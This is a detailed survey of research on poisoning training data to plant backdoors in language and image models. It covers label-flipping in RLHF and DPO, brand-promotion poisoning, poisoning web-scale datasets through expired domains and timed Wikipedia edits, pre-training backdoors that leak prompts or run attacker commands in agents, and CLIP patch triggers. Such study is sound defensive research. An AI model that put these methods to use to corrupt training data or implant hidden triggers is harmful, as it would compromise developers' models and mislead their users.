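Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who poisons human feedback in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They wanted to create a universal jailbreak backdoor, in which one secret word would make the model comply with any harmful request, including requests on topics absent from the poisoned samples.

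For "Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback", Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr started from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 comparisons. In a random share of these, they added a capitalised word to the end of the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the preferred answers, trained reward models from these fine-tuned models, and then ran PPO with the 7-billion-parameter reward model.

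The reward models were easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller model agreed with the original annotators on 73.3% of test pairs containing the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, lowered this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%. For the larger model, the figures were 76.3%, 45.1% and 28.7%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed between 73% and 77% throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

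Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, and a reward model that reversed all its usual judgements would score about 26%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the reward model therefore only leans towards harmful answers, while at 5% the reversal is nearly complete. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward gap in favour of harmful answers widened as they poisoned more of the data.

To test the finished language models, they used an unpoisoned reward model to score answers to 224 prompts, each given with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger before scoring so that it could not affect the score directly. In both sizes of language model, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% (about 2,100 comparisons) and was stronger at 10%. The trigger had no effect on unpoisoned models. At 3%, one pass of PPO was not enough to create the backdoor, but two passes produced a weaker one.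 An attack at 3% also worked when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but it generalised poorly to other harmful topics.

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and say that a 5% poisoning rate might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because honest annotators often disagree. The robustness is more impressive because the set-up favoured the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, and the prompts from the first step appeared again in the second. Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned answers in the data for the initial fine-tuning, for simplicity, and say that the attack works without this.

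Rando and Tramèr also infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, since two passes at 3% worked less well than one at 5%. But seeing the same prompts twice is different from seeing new ones. Because the dataset size was fixed, a higher rate also meant more distinct poisoned prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models and later helped to organise a trigger-finding contest with newly trained ones.

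### Promoting a name

An attacker may want to spread advertising or propaganda rather than jailbreak a model. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative light. The attack uses no trigger, so it is data poisoning without a backdoor, but the poisoned data still has to influence the model through a reward model.

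They had PaLM 2, a Google model, rewrite preferred answers to include the name, and then added three kinds of comparison to the data:

- the rewritten answer beats the original rejected one;
- the rewritten answer beats one that mentions the name with the opposite sentiment;
- the original rejected answer beats one with the opposite sentiment.

The third kind trains the reward model to score an answer with the wrong sort of mention below one with no mention. The added pairs made up 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. On the second dataset, the poisoned reward models scored an answer with a positive mention above the original preferred answer 95.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for an unpoisoned model.

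The researchers used Best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. The language model, a FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest. They did this three times. Six names, two sentiments and two datasets made 24 attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the wanted mention rose and reached at least 10%, and 18 attacks met this criterion. In ten of the twelve attacks with a positive sentiment, the model mentioned the name favourably in answer to at least 95% of prompts. Negative mentions were harder to produce. An assistant that mentions the same soft drink in almost every answer would be easy to notice, so a trigger would help the attacker.

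Best-of-N shows why both steps matter. Suppose each answer mentions the name independently with probability $p$, and the reward model always scores answers with the name higher. The best of 32 answers then contains the name with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which is about 3% if $p$ is 0.1% and 82% if $p$ is 5.3%. In the experiments, every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already mentioned the name in more than 5.3% of its answers. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used an unpoisoned reward model to select from the poisoned model's answers, it selected few that mentioned the name until most of them did. They therefore suggest taking the data for fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources.

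### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical result: for any reward, the best solution to the objective in the second step satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves the loss

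$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A flipped comparison therefore affects the language model directly, and the model does not have to generate a harmful answer first.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO with the same data and the same method of adding a trigger and flipping the labels. They report that 0.5% of the data was enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO. The saving came from how they selected the pairs:

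1. They trained a model with DPO on the clean data.
2. They used it to compute the expression inside the outer brackets of the loss for every comparison. They call this the DPO score, and it is high when the model has learned the annotator's preference firmly.
3. They took the comparisons with the highest scores, added the trigger to the prompts and flipped the labels.

The researchers trained low-rank adapters on three 7-billion-parameter models. They measured harm with a poison score, which is the difference between an unpoisoned reward model's ratings of the answers given with and without the trigger. They chose the order of subtraction so that a higher score means a more harmful effect. The table gives the results after five passes through the data.

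| Model | 0.5%, random pairs | 0.5%, selected pairs | 1%, selected pairs | 4%, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

By this measure, poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected pairs had less effect than poisoning 4% with random ones in all three models, while 1% selected pairs had about the same effect or more. Selection therefore reduced the poison needed about fourfold, rather than eightfold. The 0.5% figure fits better with GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2's answers on a scale from 1 to 5, which were 3.42 with 0.5% selected pairs and 3.43 with 4% random pairs. The figure also depends on long training. After two passes, the ratings were 2.09 with 0.5% selected pairs and 1.99 with random ones.

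Selecting the pairs also requires more from the attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a clean model on the entire dataset and then chose from all of it, whereas an annotator sees only their own prompts. The best pairs also differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Removing the 10% of the data with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected pairs but few of the randomly chosen ones.

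### Whether DPO is easier to poison

The 0.5% figure is for selected pairs under DPO, while the 4% to 5% figure is for random pairs under PPO. With random pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 4% to 5% for DPO as well. They also trained models by both methods with 10% of the pairs randomly poisoned and found similar results. The methods differed in how much selecting pairs helped the attacker. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the largest reward gap, the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts was lower than with random pairs at a rate of 3% (29.0% against 38.2%) but higher at 0.5% (49.1% against 42.5%). The 2024 experiments therefore suggest that DPO is easier to exploit than PPO for an attacker who can choose pairs from the whole dataset, but not for one who flips them at random.

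A later experiment did find a gap with random pairs. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset, trigger sentence and measure for both methods, and judged by hand whether the answers to harmful questions complied.

| Study | Training method | Models | Measure | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Reward model's score | 5%, random |
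| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, 7B | Reward model's score and GPT-4's rating | 4% to 5%, random; 0.5% to 1%, selected |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Qwen3 1.7B | ASR | 1.5% to 2%, random |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | Qwen3 and Llama 3, 1.7B to 8B | ASR | 5% not enough without poisoned fine-tuning data |

With DPO, flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.8%, and flipping 2% gave 100%. With PPO, flipping 5% had almost no effect if the earlier fine-tuning data was clean. Both results come from the same paper, so they are better evidence of a gap between DPO and PPO than a comparison across papers. However, the DPO figures come from a single small model that resisted the PPO attack even with poisoned fine-tuning data, so part of the gap could be specific to that model. The paper is also unclear about which model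 produced its main PPO results.

In the larger models, the PPO attack worked once Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the comparisons. Poisoning 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, about 90 examples, produced an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% before preference training. Clean DPO or PPO then cut this to nearly zero, but flipped comparisons restored the backdoor. This result casts doubt on Rando and Tramèr's remark that their attack does not need poisoned fine-tuning data, at least at 5%. It also agrees with Best-of-Venom, where the language model had to produce the wanted answers before the reward model could promote them.

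The choice of trigger can matter more than any of the factors above. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of the comparisons used for DPO so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular name. In Llama 3 8B, mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 percentage points when the trigger was an everyday question and by 96.6 points when it was an out-of-place word in capitals. With the everyday question, the average rise over four names ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 points across 22 models. Rates from studies with different triggers and models are therefore weak evidence about the training method.

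A model trained with DPO can also learn the attacker's preference without acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs gave an ASR of only 30% in a Pythia model and 7% in a Qwen model. But the share of poisoned pairs for which the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative rose to 98.7% and 99.6%. One explanation in the paper is that DPO rewards only the relative probability of two answers. If the preferred answer goes from one in a billion to one in a million while the other stays at one in ten million, the model has learned the preference but will still almost never write that answer.

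Theory does not predict a general advantage for either method. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal solution, so any gap between them must come from limited data or imperfect training. For a simplified class of models, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on how much poisoned data an attack on DPO needs relative to one on RLHF. DPO becomes relatively harder to attack as the attacker's target moves further from the original model, because DPO keeps the model closer to where it started. The analysis covers added comparisons, not flipped ones, and omits the difficulty of getting a language model to write a harmful answer in the first place, which seems to have protected the models trained with PPO.

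## Experiments that poison pre-training data

The attackers in the last two sections needed access to data that a developer had commissioned or selected. Pre-training data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish, but an attacker's page may not end up in a dataset. Most researchers assumed it would. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption on real datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

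### How an attacker could reach the data

Many image-text datasets are too large, or too risky under copyright and privacy law, to distribute as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. If a domain's registration later lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and put new images at the old addresses. The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are in the published list.

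Carlini and colleagues looked up which domains in these lists had expired and what a registrar would charge for them. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets that researchers use to train image models. The table gives the minimum share of each of six datasets that $1,000 would have bought, and the number of images in that share.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
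|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | about 600 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

More of the domains in older datasets have expired, so an attacker can usually buy control of a larger share of the data for the same money. But each poisoned example costs far less in the large recent datasets. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

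An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison only the copies of a dataset that people download afterwards. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and returned an error instead of an image. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, whose captions already suited the attack, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified the image they had targeted in 60% of attempts. The attack used no trigger, but it suggests that control over the images alone can be enough to poison a model.

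Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month, which developers use for training. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if Wikipedia copies the article before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can use the previous copy to predict when each article will be copied. Carlini and colleagues predicted most of these times to within about half an hour.

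A malicious edit fails if it is made after the Wikipedia article is copied, or if a volunteer reverts it before then. The researchers combined their errors in predicting the copying time with 18 months of records on how quickly volunteers revert edits, and used the pessimistic end of the range wherever a time was uncertain. With the best choice of timing, 6.5% of edits would get into the copy. For 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and in 22 of them it was higher than in English, mainly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable schedules.

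A single well-timed edit to English Wikipedia has an average chance of about 6.5% of ending up in the training data, and an attacker who cares about one article can try again. Carlini and colleagues express this as the ability to poison 6.5% of articles, but an attacker would have to try to edit every article to achieve that, and the researchers expect editing limits and bans to prevent it. They made no edits and based their estimate entirely on public records, which can't show how moderators would react to a real campaign.

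They found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. In CC-3M, one domain had changed hands and now returned different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Both weaknesses have partial remedies. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does, and six of the datasets now have these. Checking the hashes also rejects many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day while volunteers correct it. On English Wikipedia, extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers revert from 50% to 90%.

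### Poisoning 0.1% of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do with this kind of access. They trained five language models from scratch, with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, following the recipe of OLMo, a model whose code and training data are public. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's full dataset. Poison inserted at random positions made up 0.1% of these tokens, or 100 million. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both clean, which included Anthropic's data on harmlessness.

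The poison consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant. Each chat model marks the start of a turn with its own formatting, and an outside attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would choose. The researchers therefore wrote the poison in the formats of five existing models and used a different one for fine-tuning. The poison could affect the finished model only if what the model learned from it carried over to this other format.

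| Attack | Trigger | Behaviour in the poison | After clean fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Answer with random characters | Persisted, in up to 100% of outputs |
| Prompt leaking | Yes | Repeat the whole prompt | Persisted |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Comply with a harmful request | No measurable effect |
| Belief manipulation | None | Favour one product, or assert a false fact | Persisted |

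The gibberish backdoor had the clearest result. Zhang and colleagues counted an output as gibberish if another language model gave it a perplexity above 100. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than unpoisoned ones. The researchers suggest that a publisher might want such a backdoor because putting the trigger on its web pages would stop chatbots from using those pages.

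Prompt leaking matters because companies often put confidential instructions ahead of the user's question. Unpoisoned models can also leak these in response to a clever request, so Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger on poisoned models with a hand-written request on unpoisoned ones. They took the best of ten outputs and measured how much of the prompt it reproduced. The trigger extracted more text in the models with more than 1 billion parameters, but the hand-written request extracted more in the smallest model.

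Belief manipulation has no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the topic, so it is not a backdoor. The poison covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. Some of it recommended one make of printer over another, for example, and some claimed that a certain mountain is taller than Everest. On new questions about the same pairs, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than unpoisoned ones. But the test only compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers. As with DPO in the previous section, a model can shift its preference between two answers without being likely to write either.

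To test the jailbreak backdoor, the researchers added the trigger to a standard set of harmful requests and used a safety classifier to evaluate the answers. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than unpoisoned ones. The trigger did affect the output, but often by making it incoherent.

Pre-training is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for gibberish, their most effective attack. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor was still clearly present at 0.001%. In tokens, that last rate is

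$$100{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

A million tokens is a few thousand pages of text. Against a developer who trains a larger model on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 100 million tokens of poison if the attack depends on the poisoning rate, but still only 1 million if it depends on the count. The experiment can't show which is right because all five models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so whenever the researchers lowered the rate, they lowered the count by the same factor.

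Zhang and colleagues measure poisoning as a share of the training data, and argue that even 0.1% is within an attacker's reach. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's training data, so if 6.5% of its articles can be poisoned, the poisoned share is about 0.28% (they give 0.27%). This calculation treats a share of articles as a share of tokens. It also assumes that the attacker tries to edit every article and replaces all of its text, which moderators would notice. If success depended on the poisoned share, this kind of attack would be hard to carry out on a large model.

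### Poisoning rate or poison count

Souly and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the datasets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is known as Chinchilla-optimal, after earlier research on how best to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much and twice as much data. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

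The backdoor again produced gibberish. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Clean training data | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
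| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

In every row of the table, the trigger had raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 by the end of training. Souly and colleagues count a rise of 50 as a successful attack. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed. If success depended on the proportion of poisoned documents in the training data, an attacker who needed 250 for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training in every model, after the model had read a similar number of them.

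The constant count could also be the result of two effects cancelling out. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, but in this design they also had more clean data to dilute the poison. The extra runs on half and twice the data help test this explanation because they change the amount of clean data without changing the model. The attack was about as effective in those runs, although they cover only a fourfold range and only the two smaller models. Under either explanation, the attacker does not need more poisoned examples when a developer increases the size of the model and the dataset together, as is usual.

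The results of Zhang and colleagues agree reasonably well with those of Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed with about 168,000 tokens of poison and succeeded with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect at 1 million tokens but not at 100,000, the amount at their lowest poisoning rate. The comparison is rough because the poisoned texts differed in kind and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after fine-tuning.

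If 250 documents are enough regardless of the size of the dataset, an attacker whose Wikipedia edits get into a copy 6.5% of the time would need to make about 3,850 edits. That many would be conspicuous, but they would affect a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia, and the attacker could also poison pages elsewhere on the web. None of these experiments shows that the documents would get through a developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish, whereas poison for prompt leaking or belief manipulation would probably pass because it is ordinary English.

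### A backdoor that switches languages

A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to plant because the model only has to stop writing coherent text. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a backdoor that makes the model continue an English text in German. They would have preferred to test a jailbreak, but nobody can measure one during pre-training because a model without safety training will often continue a harmful text even without the trigger.

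To save money, the researchers resumed training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released saved versions from many points in training, and started from the version saved halfway through. In each poisoned sample, they inserted the trigger at a random place and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

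Souly and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on, and hardly at all on the amount of clean text in between. In a separate test, they used the same poisoned data to train three Pythia checkpoints, taken about a quarter of the way through pre-training, halfway through and near the end. All three reached a high ASR after the same number of poisoned samples, although the last had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. The checkpoints are all the same size, so faster learning in larger models can't explain this result. The researchers also report that the number of poisoned samples matters more than the poisoning rate in fine-tuning.

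A model updates its weights after each batch of training data, which for Pythia holds 1,024 samples. When a larger share of each batch was poisoned, the model had to read more poisoned samples in total before it learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned samples, so putting many in one batch partly wastes them. This would favour an ordinary attacker, whose few documents would nearly always fall in different batches.

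The figure of 250 doesn't apply to this backdoor. In the test with three versions of Pythia, poisoned batches contained only poisoned samples, and installing the backdoor took four such batches, or about 4,100 samples. The number is this high partly because packing the samples this way is inefficient, and perhaps partly because the behaviour is more demanding. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex backdoor behaviours require more poisoned samples.

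Training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoors. Once each backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, the researchers continued training on clean data only, for at least 1,700 more updates. The ASR fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 updates. The researchers had only three cases, so they draw no conclusion about which mixture lasts longest.

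In another run, they added five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and then finished training on clean data. Each tenfold increase in the number of clean updates lowered the attack success rate by roughly the same amount. Just after the poisoning, some wrong triggers also activated the backdoor, but this largely stopped during the clean training. Poisoning early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but harder to find by accident.

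### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Most people use a model only after fine-tuning and safety training, so a backdoor from pre-training has to survive both. Results differ on whether it can. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a language model and found that they mostly survived safety training, according to Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor had no measurable effect after safety training, and Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that simulated safety training reduced the German backdoor's attack success rate to almost zero.

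The jailbreak experiment provides little evidence about whether safety training removes a backdoor. In the preprint of October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety training overwrites the backdoor, and contrasted this with the results of Hubinger and colleagues. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) withdrew that explanation. Even before safety training, the poisoned models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests with the trigger, so there was no working backdoor to remove.

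The models' limited ability may partly explain why the jailbreak failed. After training on 5% of OLMo's data, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Unlike producing random characters, complying with a harmful request requires a model that can hold a conversation, and the data used before fine-tuning contained few conversations apart from the poison. Zhang and colleagues think a jailbreak may need more poison. They also say that a more capable model might learn the backdoor, in which case the failure wouldn't apply to commercial models.

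Souly and colleagues started with a working backdoor in a Pythia model. They used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, so they simulated safety training with 2,000 German questions answered in English. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on these brought the attack success rate close to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained it to follow instructions.

This version of safety training was unusually well matched to the backdoor because every example taught the model to answer in English, which contradicts what the trigger makes it do. Real safety training covers many topics and gives the model no such simple rule. The poisoned data was also concentrated in a few batches, and the model had not learned to refuse anything, so there was no conflict between a safety rule and an exception to it. The test shows that a small amount of well-chosen clean data can remove a backdoor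 planted during pre-training, but a developer could not choose the data this way without knowing what the backdoor does.

Several differences in design could explain the contrast with Hubinger and colleagues, who planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues say that this may approximate pre-training poisoning, but that it is unclear whether an attacker could realistically get access between pre-training and safety training. Using more poisoned data, and adding it later in training, may make a backdoor harder to remove. The later stage alone can't explain the contrast, because clean preference training deactivated the jailbreak backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted during fine-tuning with few poisoned examples.

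Souly and colleagues point instead to model size and the kind of training. In their account, Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors lasted best in larger models, especially ones that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, particularly from smaller models. Souly and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a fairly small model, where removal should be easiest.

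Newer evidence shows that a backdoor planted only in pre-training can survive several later stages of clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through text commands, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all of them clean. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

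They compared two triggers, a rare string of symbols and an ordinary-looking string that can occur in a user's own request. The figures below are for poison written as ordinary prose that states the link between trigger and command. In most settings, such prose worked considerably better than example conversations like those Zhang and colleagues had used.

| Model and trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
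|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary string | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary string | – | – | 51.9% |
| 0.6 billion, ordinary string | – | – | 13.1% |

These percentages are higher than an ordinary ASR would be. Hu and colleagues gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command at least once. They argue that this is realistic, since an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, a result of 92.7% would require

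$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927, \qquad p \approx 0.08$$

If some prompts work better than others, the average chance per attempt must be higher than 8%, but the headline figure isn't enough to calculate how much higher. The same calculation gives about 0.3% for the rare string, a rate many researchers would report as a failed attack. The backdoor clearly exists, because unpoisoned models never produced the command and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs without the trigger.

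DPO made almost no difference here, whereas it deactivated Sanderson and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor. One likely reason is that preference data on harmlessness trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a jailbreak backdoor, but teaches an agent little about which command to run in an unusual situation. Examples of correct computer use also teach it little about this, as long as they don't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues explain the success of their prose documents similarly, suggesting that clean training may teach the agent how to use its tools without correcting a false belief about when to use them.

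Before fine-tuning, the trigger rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, and the attack success rate rose. A developer who tested the model right after pre-training could therefore have missed the backdoor.

The gibberish backdoor that persisted in Zhang and colleagues' models fits this pattern less well, since all fine-tuning teaches a model to write sensible answers. But none of the clean examples contained the trigger, and a model can learn to write well in general while still producing gibberish after the trigger. It is unclear why the German backdoor did not survive in the same way. It may have been weaker, or English answers to German questions may have corrected it more directly than good answers to ordinary questions corrected the gibberish.

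Definitions of persistence also differ. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, and Hu and colleagues do so if it succeeds once in 32 attempts. A backdoor that works once in a hundred attempts could count as persistent by either standard. Souly and colleagues report the average attack success rate (ASR), which would be only 1% for the same backdoor.

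Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size in every setting. In the 4-billion-parameter model, some effect remained even at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues had found a clear effect of size only for prompt leaking. Commercial models are much larger than any in these experiments and go through much more fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could test this by adding harmless backdoors to their own pre-training data at several poisoning rates and checking which ones still work in the finished model.

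## Experiments on image encoders and image generators

Systems that handle pictures often rely on an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Developers use CLIP to classify and search images and as part of larger systems, so a backdoor in it may reach products whose makers never handled the poisoned data.

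### How contrastive training creates an opening

CLIP's two encoders produce embeddings of the same length, scaled so that each is a vector of length 1. The similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ is the product $u_i \cdot v_j$. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training uses batches of $N$ pairs, and each batch is a matching exercise. The probability that the model gives to caption $j$ for image $i$ is

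$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_i \cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. If $q_{ii}$ is the corresponding probability of finding the right image for caption $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\log p_{ii} + \log q_{ii}\big)$$

Training lowers the first term by moving the image embedding $u_i$ in the direction $v_i - \sum_j p_{ij}v_j$. This pulls the embedding towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions, most strongly from those to which the model wrongly assigns a high probability.

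Suppose an attacker adds the same small patch to a few hundred unrelated pictures and gives each one a caption about a banana. Training moves the embeddings of these pictures towards those of banana captions. The pictures have only the patch in common, so the encoder can lower the loss most easily by learning to move an embedding in that direction whenever the patch is present. After training, adding the patch to any other picture has the same effect.

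To classify pictures with CLIP, a user writes one caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption most similar to the picture. The backdoor works in any such task whose categories include the target, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the model will be used for.

### Attacks through the training data

Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, planted this kind of backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on 400,000 pairs. The trigger was a patch of randomly coloured stripes, each one pixel wide. With 2,000 poisoned pairs (0.5% of the data), the model labelled 99.8% of patched ImageNet test images as bananas. With 200 pairs (0.05%), the attack success rate (ASR) was still 92%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would give "banana" 0.1% of the time.

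The experiment started from a trained model because training CLIP from scratch is expensive. It also kept the dataset size fixed, so it can't show whether 200 pairs would be enough among 400 million. An attacker who buys expired domains would also need captions that already name the target.

In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used access to the model they meant to poison to optimise a trigger patch. They adjusted the patch until pictures carrying it had embeddings close to those of the target caption and of real pictures of the target class, a method they call dual-embedding optimisation. Because these embeddings are already close to the target before poisoning, the poisoned training has to change the weights less, and later training on clean data is less likely to undo the change. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this attack in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by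 Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. Its attack success rate was 99.83%, compared with 82.69% for an ordinary patch.

Some encoders learn from pictures alone. Training pulls together the embeddings of two random crops of the same picture, so the second crop takes the place of a caption. *CorruptEncoder* (2024) exploits this by placing the trigger and an object of the target class side by side on a background. One crop often contains the trigger and the other the object, so the encoder learns to give them similar embeddings. The paper reports ASRs above 90% with three pictures of the target object and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Taking both crops from neighbouring parts of the picture weakened the attack but made the encoder less useful.

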